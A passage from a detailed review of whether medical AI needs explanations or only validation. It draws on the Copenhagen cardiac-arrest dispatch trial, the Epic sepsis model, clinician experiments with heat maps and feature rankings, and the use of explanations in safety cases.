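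The reply is right that the clinician can check the glucose value, but she cannot tell from a feature attribution whether the model gave that value the right weight, as the mistyped interaction term showed.

The claim about false confidence concerns behaviour. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, describes research in which experts rated medical advice as less reliable when they believed it came from AI, but were just as influenced by it. Doctors' stated scepticism may therefore protect them very little. But the research varied the supposed source of the advice, not the explanation, so it supports the claim only indirectly.

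Ghassemi still supported some kinds of transparency. She wanted doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data came from a different population, and auditors to use explanations to look for flaws and bias. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* responds that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system, increase the combined accuracy of clinicians and software, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments can also test whether explanations bring the first two benefits.

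### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

An emergency-call system in Copenhagen gives dispatchers accurate advice without reasons. When someone's heart stops, a bystander has to start chest compressions within minutes, so the dispatcher must recognise the arrest from what the caller says. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a neural network that turns the call into text and a classifier that updates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passes a threshold, the software displays an alert but does not show what prompted it.

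*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of a model that alerts dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. When the model flagged a call, the software randomly showed or hid the alert. The researchers then used a national registry to identify the calls that were actual arrests, and analysed 654 of them.

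| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the alerts may still be useful. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition is −2 to +7 points.

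Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. Its detection rate in an earlier study of recorded calls was 84.1%. But about 82% of the alerts in the group that saw them were false. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. The model also missed a quarter of all calls because its server was too small, a problem that no test of its accuracy on recordings would have shown.

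The trial supports London's demand for prospective testing, since the earlier study of recorded calls measured the model's accuracy correctly but did not show that the alerts would have so little effect. The trial also shows a weakness in relying on accuracy, because accurate advice cannot help patients if staff don't act on it.

### Whether the dispatchers needed an explanation

Julia Amann, who had led the 2020 paper in favour of explainability, later examined this system with a larger group. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) uses discussions from four workshops to compare two possible futures for the system, one with explanations and one without. Blomberg and another member of the group had initiated the system.

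Amann and colleagues argued that, without explanations, only excellent performance in high-quality randomised trials could justify widespread use. Developers would have to show that the model works for every dialect and accent in Denmark, or make it detect speech it processes poorly and withhold its prediction. Dispatchers in a trial would also have to trust the system before the trial has shown that they should, and if they ignore it, the trial fails. To address this, Amann and colleagues suggested teaching dispatchers about the earlier evidence and how to respond to alerts.

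To explain an alert, the software might highlight the words that contributed most to it, perhaps using LIME. Dispatchers could then see that the alert was based on a phrase they had dismissed, or on something irrelevant. Developers would have to validate these explanations too, and dispatchers would have to understand them in seconds.

Under the protocol Amann and colleagues describe, a dispatcher who disagrees with the unexplained system must ask the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The answer is better evidence of a cardiac arrest than an explanation that highlights a phrase, and it doesn't depend on the model. Amann and colleagues therefore overstate her difficulty when they conclude that the system hardly counts as decision support because she can only comply or refuse. An explanation could still help her decide which question to ask.

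Amann and colleagues suggested that dispatchers may have failed to act on alerts because they distrusted the system, and that a lack of explanation may have caused this distrust. False alarms are at least as likely a cause. The trial had no group that received explanations, so it cannot separate the two causes. Amann and colleagues nevertheless oppose any law making explainability compulsory and recommend assessing each system individually.

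### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic sepsis model went into much wider use with much less testing. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Several external validations independent of the company, including one that Andrew Wong and colleagues published in 2021, found poor discrimination and calibration. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUCs in such studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

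*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists likely reasons for the poor results: the model used antibiotics as an input, its developers had compared it with non-clinical outcome labels, and it did not generalize well to new hospitals.

An explanation would probably have exposed the antibiotic problem. If an alert had listed "antibiotics ordered" among its reasons, the doctor who ordered them would have realised that the software was partly repeating her own suspicion. But feature attributions would not have revealed the unsuitable labels, because the label is what the model learns to predict, not one of its inputs. They also would not have shown that the risks were badly calibrated at a particular hospital, which can only be found by comparing the predicted risks with outcomes among that hospital's own patients.

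*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression with fixed coefficients. Anyone who had the coefficients could have followed the calculation, but hospitals still ended up with a poor model.

In 2022, Epic replaced its earlier model with a large set of decision trees, which is harder to interpret. Hospitals could tune the new model to their own records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned the new version. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one, which did better on every measure at every site. This fits London's claim that opacity need not prevent improvement, but it doesn't show that opacity caused the improvement, since Epic had also addressed earlier faults in the design.

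The new version still works differently from one health system to another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. A patient with a score of 30 would set off the alarm at only two of the four systems. At these settings, 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis during their stay. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within 12 hours.

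As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Published evidence against a model is evidently not always enough to end its use. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version saves lives.

### One patient, changing practice and responsibility

Validation measures performance across a group of patients, so it doesn't show whether an output is wrong for one patient, for example because the laboratory swapped a blood sample. Supporters of validation can answer that explaining the calculation would not reveal the swap either. A clinician might notice it if the lactate value looked implausible for the patient, but seeing that value requires only a list of inputs. Software could also warn that a patient is unlike those in the training data, as Ghassemi and Amann both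 suggest in different forms. Such a warning can't catch every error, because a swapped sample may produce ordinary values.

Validation results can also go out of date. Ghassemi gives the example of a pandemic, in which a model can start to give wrong predictions before anyone updates it. Using a model can also distort later tests of it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely.

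An explanation may help a hospital decide what to monitor, although it does not show by itself that a model is out of date. For example, a hospital that knows its model depends heavily on lactate has a reason to retest the model after buying a new analyser. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem insofar as it undermines a model's ability to generalise or clinicians' ability to work well with it.

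The dispute about responsibility is harder to settle by testing. Freyer and colleagues report that some ethicists think accountability requires giving reasons, and that others fear nobody could be held responsible for harm caused by opaque advice. Durán and Jongsma reply that a clinician is justified in using a sufficiently reliable system. Kempt and Nagel suggest getting a second clinician's opinion when the doctor and the software disagree, but a dispatcher in the middle of a call has no time to do so.

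A clinician can give good reasons for an action without describing the model. A Copenhagen dispatcher could say that the alert prompted her to ask about breathing and that the caller said there was none. If she ignored a true alert, she could say that four in five alerts are false, but that would be a poor answer to the family unless she had also asked about breathing. Patients who want to contest a decision need more information. Ploug and Holm would tell them enough about the system's data, possible biases, performance and role in the decision to do so. Most of this information describes the product, so a hospital can provide it even when the model is opaque.

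### What validation would have to include

To replace explanation altogether, validation would have to cover the hospital that uses the model, the groups of patients treated there, the accuracy of the model's risk estimates, changes over time and the effect on patients. Neither system has evidence on all of these.

| Requirement | Copenhagen call system | Epic model, second version |
|---|---|---|
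| Local testing | Tested on the city's own calls, first recorded and then live | Tested at four health systems; others need their own tests |
| Results for subgroups | No results by accent or dialect in the trial | No major unexplained differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity |
| Calibration | Not reported; staff see an alert, not a risk | Examined separately at each system |
| Monitoring | Alerts recorded for 16 months | Only the period just after introduction studied |
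| Trial with outcomes | Randomised, but designed to measure recognition and not survival | None in this study |

It is difficult to test a model's performance on subgroups, even in a large city. Suppose 2% of the 1,110 arrests in Copenhagen, or 22, involved callers with a particular accent, and the model detected 19 of them. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 67% to 95%, so 16 months of calls would not be enough to determine whether the model detected arrests as well for these callers as for others.

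Trials that measure patient outcomes are harder still. If alerts raised survival from 10% to 12%, a trial would need roughly 7,700 arrests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate of the Copenhagen trial, that would take more than 15 years, and the developers would surely have replaced the model by then. Several cities could run the trial together, but they would have to keep the software and protocol stable throughout.

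Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. A hospital that skips this testing has no good grounds for trusting the tool's output, and dropping the demand for explanations would remove one of the few checks its clinicians have left.

Cinà and colleagues argue that developers need not choose between thorough evaluation and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. Developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins and to decide which patient characteristics the trial should balance between its groups.

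## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Specialists who screen a model before a trial can study its explanations for as long as they need, but a clinician at the bedside sees one estimate for one patient. Advocates hope that showing an explanation with each estimate will help clinicians follow correct estimates and reject wrong ones. Several research teams have tested this in experiments with clinicians.

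### What a fair test needs

In a fair test of explanations, two groups of clinicians get the same advice about the same patients, but only one group sees an explanation. With the invented model, one group would see "40%" and the other "40%, because of high lactate and fast breathing". If researchers compared the explained estimate with no estimate, any improvement could be due to the number alone. Adding a group that gets no advice would still help show whether the software helps or harms overall.

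Some of the advice also has to be wrong. For example, the researchers could sometimes show 83%, as the model with the mistyped interaction term would. If all the advice were right, accuracy would rise whether an explanation made clinicians better at judging the advice or just more likely to follow it, and the researchers couldn't tell which had happened.

Researchers therefore need to measure reliance as well as accuracy. They can record how often clinicians who were wrong at first adopt correct advice (a), and how often clinicians who were right at first resist incorrect advice (r). Suppose clinicians alone are right with probability p, the model is right with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated. Accuracy with advice is then roughly

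q[p + (1 − p)a] + (1 − q)pr

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians who answered clinical cases with a language model's advice. When a citation supported the advice, physicians who would have been wrong on their own accepted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but physicians who would have been right rejected incorrect advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%. For physicians who are right 70% of the time on their own, these changes would raise accuracy from 79% to 86% if the model is right in 90% of cases, but lower it from 74% to 66% if the model is right in only 60%. The break-even point is a model that is right about 76% of the time, so a persuasive explanation can help with one model and do harm with another. The study relied on physicians' judgement of whether a citation supported the advice, so the citations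 may not have caused the whole difference.

### Respiratory failure with sound and biased models

In a 2023 JAMA paper, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported an experiment close to this design with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital inpatients in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

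The clinicians judged three diagnoses in each of eight cases, two without AI and six with a model's ratings of the same diagnoses. The model was sound in three of the six cases and deliberately biased in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, so a clinician who understood them could have seen that the model was not using the lungs.

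Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of advice, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps failed as a safeguard, since clinicians who saw them with a biased model still did much worse than with no AI. Whether they helped a little is uncertain. Clinicians with heat maps lost 2.3 points less than those without them (calculated from unrounded figures), but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2, so heat maps could have recovered more than half of the loss or made it worse. If the true benefit is 2.3 points, an experiment of this kind would need more than 4,000 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

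Taken at face value, the figures slightly favour heat maps. With ratings alone, the AI would lower average accuracy if more than about 20% of its ratings were biased in this way, compared with about 33% when heat maps are added. A hospital would still do better to find the biased model and remove it.

Jabbour explains the failure by saying that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. Heat maps make this hard because they often miss the diseased area even when the model is sound. A doctor who knows this may mistake a bright patch over a bone for ordinary imprecision when it could be a sign that the model is flawed.

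### Sepsis doses and feature rankings

Doctors often disagree about how to treat sepsis, and nobody knows the best dose for each patient, so researchers can more easily measure how much advice changes doctors' decisions than whether it improves them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor saw 16 patients under four conditions: no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the doses an AI system recommended, and the AI's doses explained by a simple ranking of the most important inputs.

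The AI's recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose without advice, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted it by 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. The explanation therefore added no measurable influence. The AI's dose alone may already have moved the doctors as far as they were willing to go, or the explanation may have been unconvincing. Several doctors commented that the inputs it listed seemed physiologically implausible.

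Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5 on average, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. This is another reason to doubt that surveys of clinicians' preferences can show what will help them.

### Dangerous advice in a simulated ward

The same research group then built a mock intensive care unit with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports how 38 doctors responded to doses recommended by a fictitious AI system. Each doctor treated six patients, four with safe recommendations and two with dangerous ones, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

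Doctors said they would stop 83% of the AI's dangerous dose recommendations if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. Including doctors who asked for a senior opinion raises the figure to 92%. The nurse's attempts to change their minds succeeded only 5% of the time.

These results are encouraging for human oversight, but they provide little evidence about the effect of explanations, because every recommendation came with four of them. Unsafe advice was also unusually easy to recognise, since the researchers defined it as extreme overdosing or underdosing. The doctors knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively, which may have made them more careful.

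The doctors' caution would also have led them to stop 29% of the safe recommendations. If one recommendation in 20 were dangerous, about 87% of those they stopped would be safe. Some decisions to stop safe recommendations may have reflected reasonable differences of opinion, but on a real ward so many interruptions could make staff stop using the system.

Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the doctors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was dangerous and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommended dose. Individual explanations received an average of 94 fixations for dangerous advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

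The sample was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. But the doctors did not look more at the monitor or the chart after dangerous advice either, which suggests that they recognised the danger from the dose itself and what they already knew about the patient. A moderately wrong dose would be much harder to recognise this way.

### Improving on poor advice without an explanation

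Doctors can also improve on advice that is wrong in less obvious ways. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. Its recommendations appeared better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but its performance fell significantly for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and for those with a wide range of reasonable treatments.

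The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians complex cases of this kind. They varied whether the advice recommended one treatment, listed two or three options to consider, or listed up to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
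| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better when given a single recommendation than when told which options to avoid, although no form of advice led to significantly different results from no advice. Physicians who received a poor single recommendation often moved to a similar but better treatment, and some wrote that the recommendation had made them reconsider the patient. The researchers had expected lists of options to protect physicians from poor advice by leaving them more room to think, but one physician who saw several options found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

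The experiment shows that physicians can correct an AI system by reconsidering the patient, and that extra information about the AI's preferences can divert some of their attention. It cannot show that explanations are useless, because it did not compare advice with and without reasons.

### Chest X-rays and the best case for explanations

Explanations have helped more when they point to something a clinician can check immediately. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Their balanced accuracy was 79.1% with unexplained AI and 83.8% with explained AI (95% confidence interval for the difference: 1.1 to 8.3 points).

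Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain must have come from the healthy images. The share of these that radiologists correctly cleared would have risen from about 68% to 77%. This is the strongest evidence here that an explanation can make clinicians more discerning, because fewer false alarms matter as much to a radiologist as more detections. But the task was favourable, because a radiologist can look at a suspected lesion and decide whether it is there.

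In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) also found gains in accuracy, but they gave participants only correct advice. They asked 222 physicians to diagnose patients from chest X-rays, with or without markings that showed where the abnormality was. The markings improved accuracy by 5.66% among internal medicine and emergency physicians. Radiologists' 3.41% improvement was not statistically significant.

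The experiment shows that accurate markings help doctors who are not radiologists. It does not show what would happen if the markings highlighted a harmless shadow. It also does not establish that radiologists benefit less. Both groups improved, and although only the non-radiologists' improvement was statistically significant, that does not prove the groups differ. On the hardest case, the markings seemed to help radiologists considerably.

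Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, compared local and global explanations. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* reports that 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, read chest X-rays with AI advice. Local explanations pointed to an area of the image, while global ones gave more general reasoning and similar images from earlier examinations. According to the summary in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), radiologists were more accurate with local explanations and more receptive to the AI's advice.

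Prinster and colleagues found that the type of explanation affected performance and trust even when physicians were unaware of the effect. Physicians' higher receptivity to the advice is therefore a risk as well as a benefit. Comparing two explanations also doesn't show whether either is better than the same advice without an explanation.

### Tests that measure the whole package

In some promising systems, the effect of the explanations cannot be separated from that of the rest of the system. Lundberg, who co-wrote the SHAP paper, and colleagues developed Prescience to predict hypoxaemia, or dangerously low blood oxygen, during general anaesthesia. According to *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, Prescience uses standard operating-room sensors and displays the risk and the factors behind it in real time.

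If anaesthetists do better with Prescience than without it, the risk estimate, the explanation or both may be responsible. The explanation could plausibly matter in this setting, because an anaesthetist who sees that a ventilator setting is raising the risk can check it immediately. Testing this would require a third group that sees the same risk estimate without the factors behind it.

The same review describes a trial of an early warning system for low blood pressure during surgery. Patients had low blood pressure for a median of 8.0 minutes with the system and 32.7 minutes with standard care. This is good evidence that machine-learning warnings can change what happens in an operating theatre, but the trial again compares a whole system with no system.

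*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* has the same limitation in a less urgent setting. Twenty physicians predicted whether treatment would control each lung-cancer patient's disease, first on their own and then with a model's prediction and SHAP values. Their sensitivity rose from 72% to 87% and their accuracy from 57% to 65%, but the gain could have come from the prediction, the SHAP values or a second look at the same patient.

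### What the 2026 reviews found

Reviews of many experiments are less favourable than the best individual results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies that each included at least 30 health professionals. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, 5 found an improvement, 6 (including Jabbour's experiment) found no effect and 2 found a decline.

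These counts show that the studies disagree, but they don't measure the probability that an explanation will help. They give a small study as much weight as a large one, and a study may find no effect because it had too few participants. Jackson and colleagues also defined explanation broadly, as anything described in a study as meant to explain, support or clarify the advice.

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) assessed 34 imaging studies that directly measured decisions. They classified 23 as positive, 6 as mixed, 4 as showing no effect and 1 as negative, but some of the positive results were due to the AI itself rather than its explanation.

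In one study, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. Ud Din and colleagues count the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect. However, the prediction alone accounts for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points, and the extra 0.8 from the heat map was not statistically significant. When heat maps led neurosurgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

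The imaging studies are also of low quality. Nearly two-thirds of them involved ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias. Small studies may be easier to publish when their results are striking, which would make the total look better than it should.

### Whether the advice was right

Separating correct from incorrect AI advice explains much of the disagreement between studies. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explanations made clinicians more willing to accept correct advice. In three, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained an incorrect recommendation, as advocates of explanations would want.

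Only six of the imaging studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found a negative effect, one found no effect and one had mixed results. One of the negative studies, the Pavia study of COVID-19 predictions, had no comparison group without explanations, which weakens the evidence of harm. The evidence of protection is also weaker than it first appears, because the two positive studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

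In a larger experiment covering 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions, which is consistent with Jabbour's results. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main count because researchers had designed the explanations by hand.

Explanations often fail to expose wrong advice because a wrong output can have a normal-looking explanation. If a model misclassifies a harmless shadow as a tumour, its heat map will highlight the shadow, as a radiologist would expect. This gives her a reason to re-examine the shadow but not to doubt the model. The insulin experiment with scrambled explanations covered the opposite case, in which the advice was sound but the explanations were not.

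### Which type of explanation works best

Ud Din and colleagues suggest that explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases or counterfactual images, work better than heat maps. They reason that clinicians have to compare examples actively but can glance at a heat map and move on. In one of the studies behind this view, 16 clinicians saw similar cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, much as the Dutch paediatricians had requested, and were better at judging how reliable the AI was.

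Explaining a model's output with examples is promising but unproven. The most rigorous study in favour of this approach randomly assigned 118 people, who were not clinical experts, to counterfactual images or one of two heat-map methods. The main advantages of the counterfactual images were in understanding, trust and satisfaction. Prinster and colleagues found evidence against using examples, since their global explanations used similar images and did worse than local ones.

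Another possibility is that each type of explanation helps clinicians catch a different kind of mistake. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about software that determines how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions but did not show how the software used those lesions to assign a stage, so checking the lesions would not have revealed an error in the staging rules.

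More detail does not reliably help either. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations: first a confidence score, then the tumour's location, then both. They found the fuller versions harder to understand and were less accurate with them than with the simplest version of the AI.

Most of this evidence concerns generic explanation methods. Feature attributions and heat maps appeared in 37 of the 51 imaging studies, while explanations based on concepts that clinicians use appeared in six. The earlier tests with melanoma images, insulin doses and added clinical context are too few, and their results too mixed, to show whether problem-specific explanations work better.

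### Experience

Experienced clinicians tend to be better at resisting wrong advice, but they have less to gain from right advice. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect recommendations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which explanations increased automation bias among members of the public, while experienced physicians were more resilient.

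Under the earlier formula, with the same changes in reliance, a doctor who is right 90% of the time on her own would benefit only if the model were right more than about 92% of the time. The threshold was 76% for the doctor who is right 70% of the time. The same persuasive display could therefore improve a junior doctor's decisions and worsen a consultant's.

In the 2023 sepsis experiment, doctors' years of practice had little or no relation to how closely they followed the AI. But Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which explanations helped experts and not others when the AI was uncertain. This makes sense because a specialist can use a list of reasons to decide between two close possibilities, while a beginner may not know what the reasons imply.

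### Decision time

Explanations have not always slowed doctors down. In the 2023 sepsis experiment, doctors took 79 seconds per patient when shown only the AI's recommended dose, and 83 seconds both when an explanation was added and when they had no advice. The differences were not statistically significant. The explanation may have been quick to read, or doctors may have ignored it, which would also fit its lack of influence on their doses.

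A few seconds would not matter for a sepsis prescription, but could matter to a dispatcher trying to recognise a cardiac arrest. These figures also do not show how long a careful check takes. An explanation helps a nurse when it prompts her to repeat a suspicious oxygen reading, but repeating the reading takes longer than only reading the explanation.

Time pressure also changes how much clinicians rely on AI advice. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a time limit made clinicians less accurate on their own, but AI advice restored their accuracy to that of clinicians without a limit, because they relied on the advice more. This is a strong argument for accurate software in emergencies, but clinicians who rely on advice because they are short of time would probably also do so when it is wrong.

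The experiments suggest that having enough time does not ensure that clinicians review advice, although the FDA treats lack of time as the reason they cannot review urgent advice. Doctors in the simulated ward had no time pressure and spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient, yet they showed no clear sign of turning to the explanations when the advice was dangerous.

Asking clinicians to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's advice may not help. In the apartment-price experiments, people who gave their own estimate first made better use of the formula. But Jackson and colleagues cite a clinical study in which participants performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Until researchers repeat the comparison with urgent decisions, hospitals have no firm basis for choosing either order.

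### Live care

Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases, stored images or simulations. Only 2 of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical care, and 12 used simulated AI. Participants in studies outside real care know that their mistakes won't harm a patient. They also have only the information on the screen, while a doctor on a ward can examine the patient, wait for another result or ask a colleague.

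Experiments often find that clinicians follow wrong advice, but in live care they may instead ignore good advice. Jackson and colleagues cite two deployments in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their own judgement, so patients' outcomes did not change. The Copenhagen dispatchers also gained little from accurate alerts. If staff ignore a good system, a persuasive explanation could help patients, but the same explanation would be dangerous with a poor system.

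A review by Ud Din and colleagues found four imaging studies in real or nearly real clinical encounters. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while they assessed chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study reported a significant diagnostic improvement across three centres. As the review describes them, neither result separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

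None of the 51 imaging studies measured patient outcomes, and none followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to trust the explanations or stopped reading them. A hospital could collect this evidence by adapting the Copenhagen trial's design. It would give every clinician the same risk estimate, randomly show or hide the reasons for it, and compare decisions, delays and deaths.

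## Using explanations to find faults before a system is deployed

Explanations may be more useful to developers, safety assessors and regulators than to clinicians at the bedside, because these groups can examine hundreds of cases before anyone uses the system. Suppose a model misuses one of its inputs in 5% of patients. A doctor with one patient has a 5% chance of encountering the fault, while an assessor who examines 100 randomly chosen patients has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one affected case. The assessor still has to recognise the fault, but can test a suspicion by altering the input and running the model again. If the suspicion is correct, the developer can repair the model for every future patient, as the pneumonia researchers could after reading the rule about asthma.

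### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one broad claim, such as "this model is safe for planning ward rounds". Engineers divide that claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly. They often draw the argument as a tree that shows reviewers which claims still lack support.

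Before writing the case, engineers list the hazards. One hazard of the invented model is a falsely low estimate that delays a patient's move to intensive care. The engineers judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, then set requirements to reduce it. For example, they might require the software to withhold its estimate if nobody has measured lactate.

Conventional software has a written specification to test against. A machine-learning model has no such specification for the rule it learned, because nobody wrote the rule. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, argue that explanations can partly fill this gap by letting specialists judge what the model has learned. They match different kinds of explanation to different stages of development:

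- While preparing the data, developers can pick out typical patients to summarise a large dataset.
- During training, they can trace a wrong prediction to the past patients who contributed most to it.
- During validation, clinicians can review a ranking of the model's inputs, and counterfactuals can indicate how easily its output changes.

Ordinary software testing checks whether programmers built the software correctly and whether its results are repeatable, and Jia and colleagues see no role for explanations in either check.

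### Weaning patients from a ventilator

Jia and colleagues used the extubation model described earlier as their case study. Staff who remove a breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while removing it too late causes the patient more discomfort and a higher risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement was therefore that the "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". The model is a convolutional neural network, trained on the public intensive care database MIMIC-III, that predicts whether a patient will be ready for extubation within the next hour.

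The researchers first chose a type of model. They picked the network, planning to explain it afterwards, because it had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. They did not report results for an additive model or a modern points score, the readable models most likely to have narrowed the gap. A random forest reached only 0.748, below logistic regression, which is unusual and may mean that the alternatives were at some disadvantage.

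The researchers next had to decide whether to train the network on failed extubations, in which patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours. Staff may have removed these patients' tubes too early, so a network trained on their records could learn to make the same mistake. The researchers trained one network with these records and one without, and the two had similar accuracy. They then picked a test patient for whom the two networks gave different predictions. The correct answer was to continue ventilation, but the network trained with the failed extubations predicted that the patient was ready to have the tube removed.

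To trace the error, they used influence functions, which estimate how the error for a test patient would change if one training record counted slightly more:

influence of record z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on a record, ∇L is how that error changes as each adjustable number changes, and H describes how sharply the total error curves. For example, a model might have only one adjustable number, the risk it gives every patient. If 4 of 10 past patients deteriorated, that risk is 0.4. If L is half the squared error, H is 1 and ∇L is the prediction minus the outcome, which is 1 for patients who deteriorated and 0 for those who stayed well. For a test patient who stayed well, ∇L is 0.4. A past patient who deteriorated has a ∇L of −0.6 and an influence of +0.24, so giving that record more weight makes the test patient's prediction worse. A past patient who stayed well has an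 influence of −0.16, so giving that record more weight improves the prediction.

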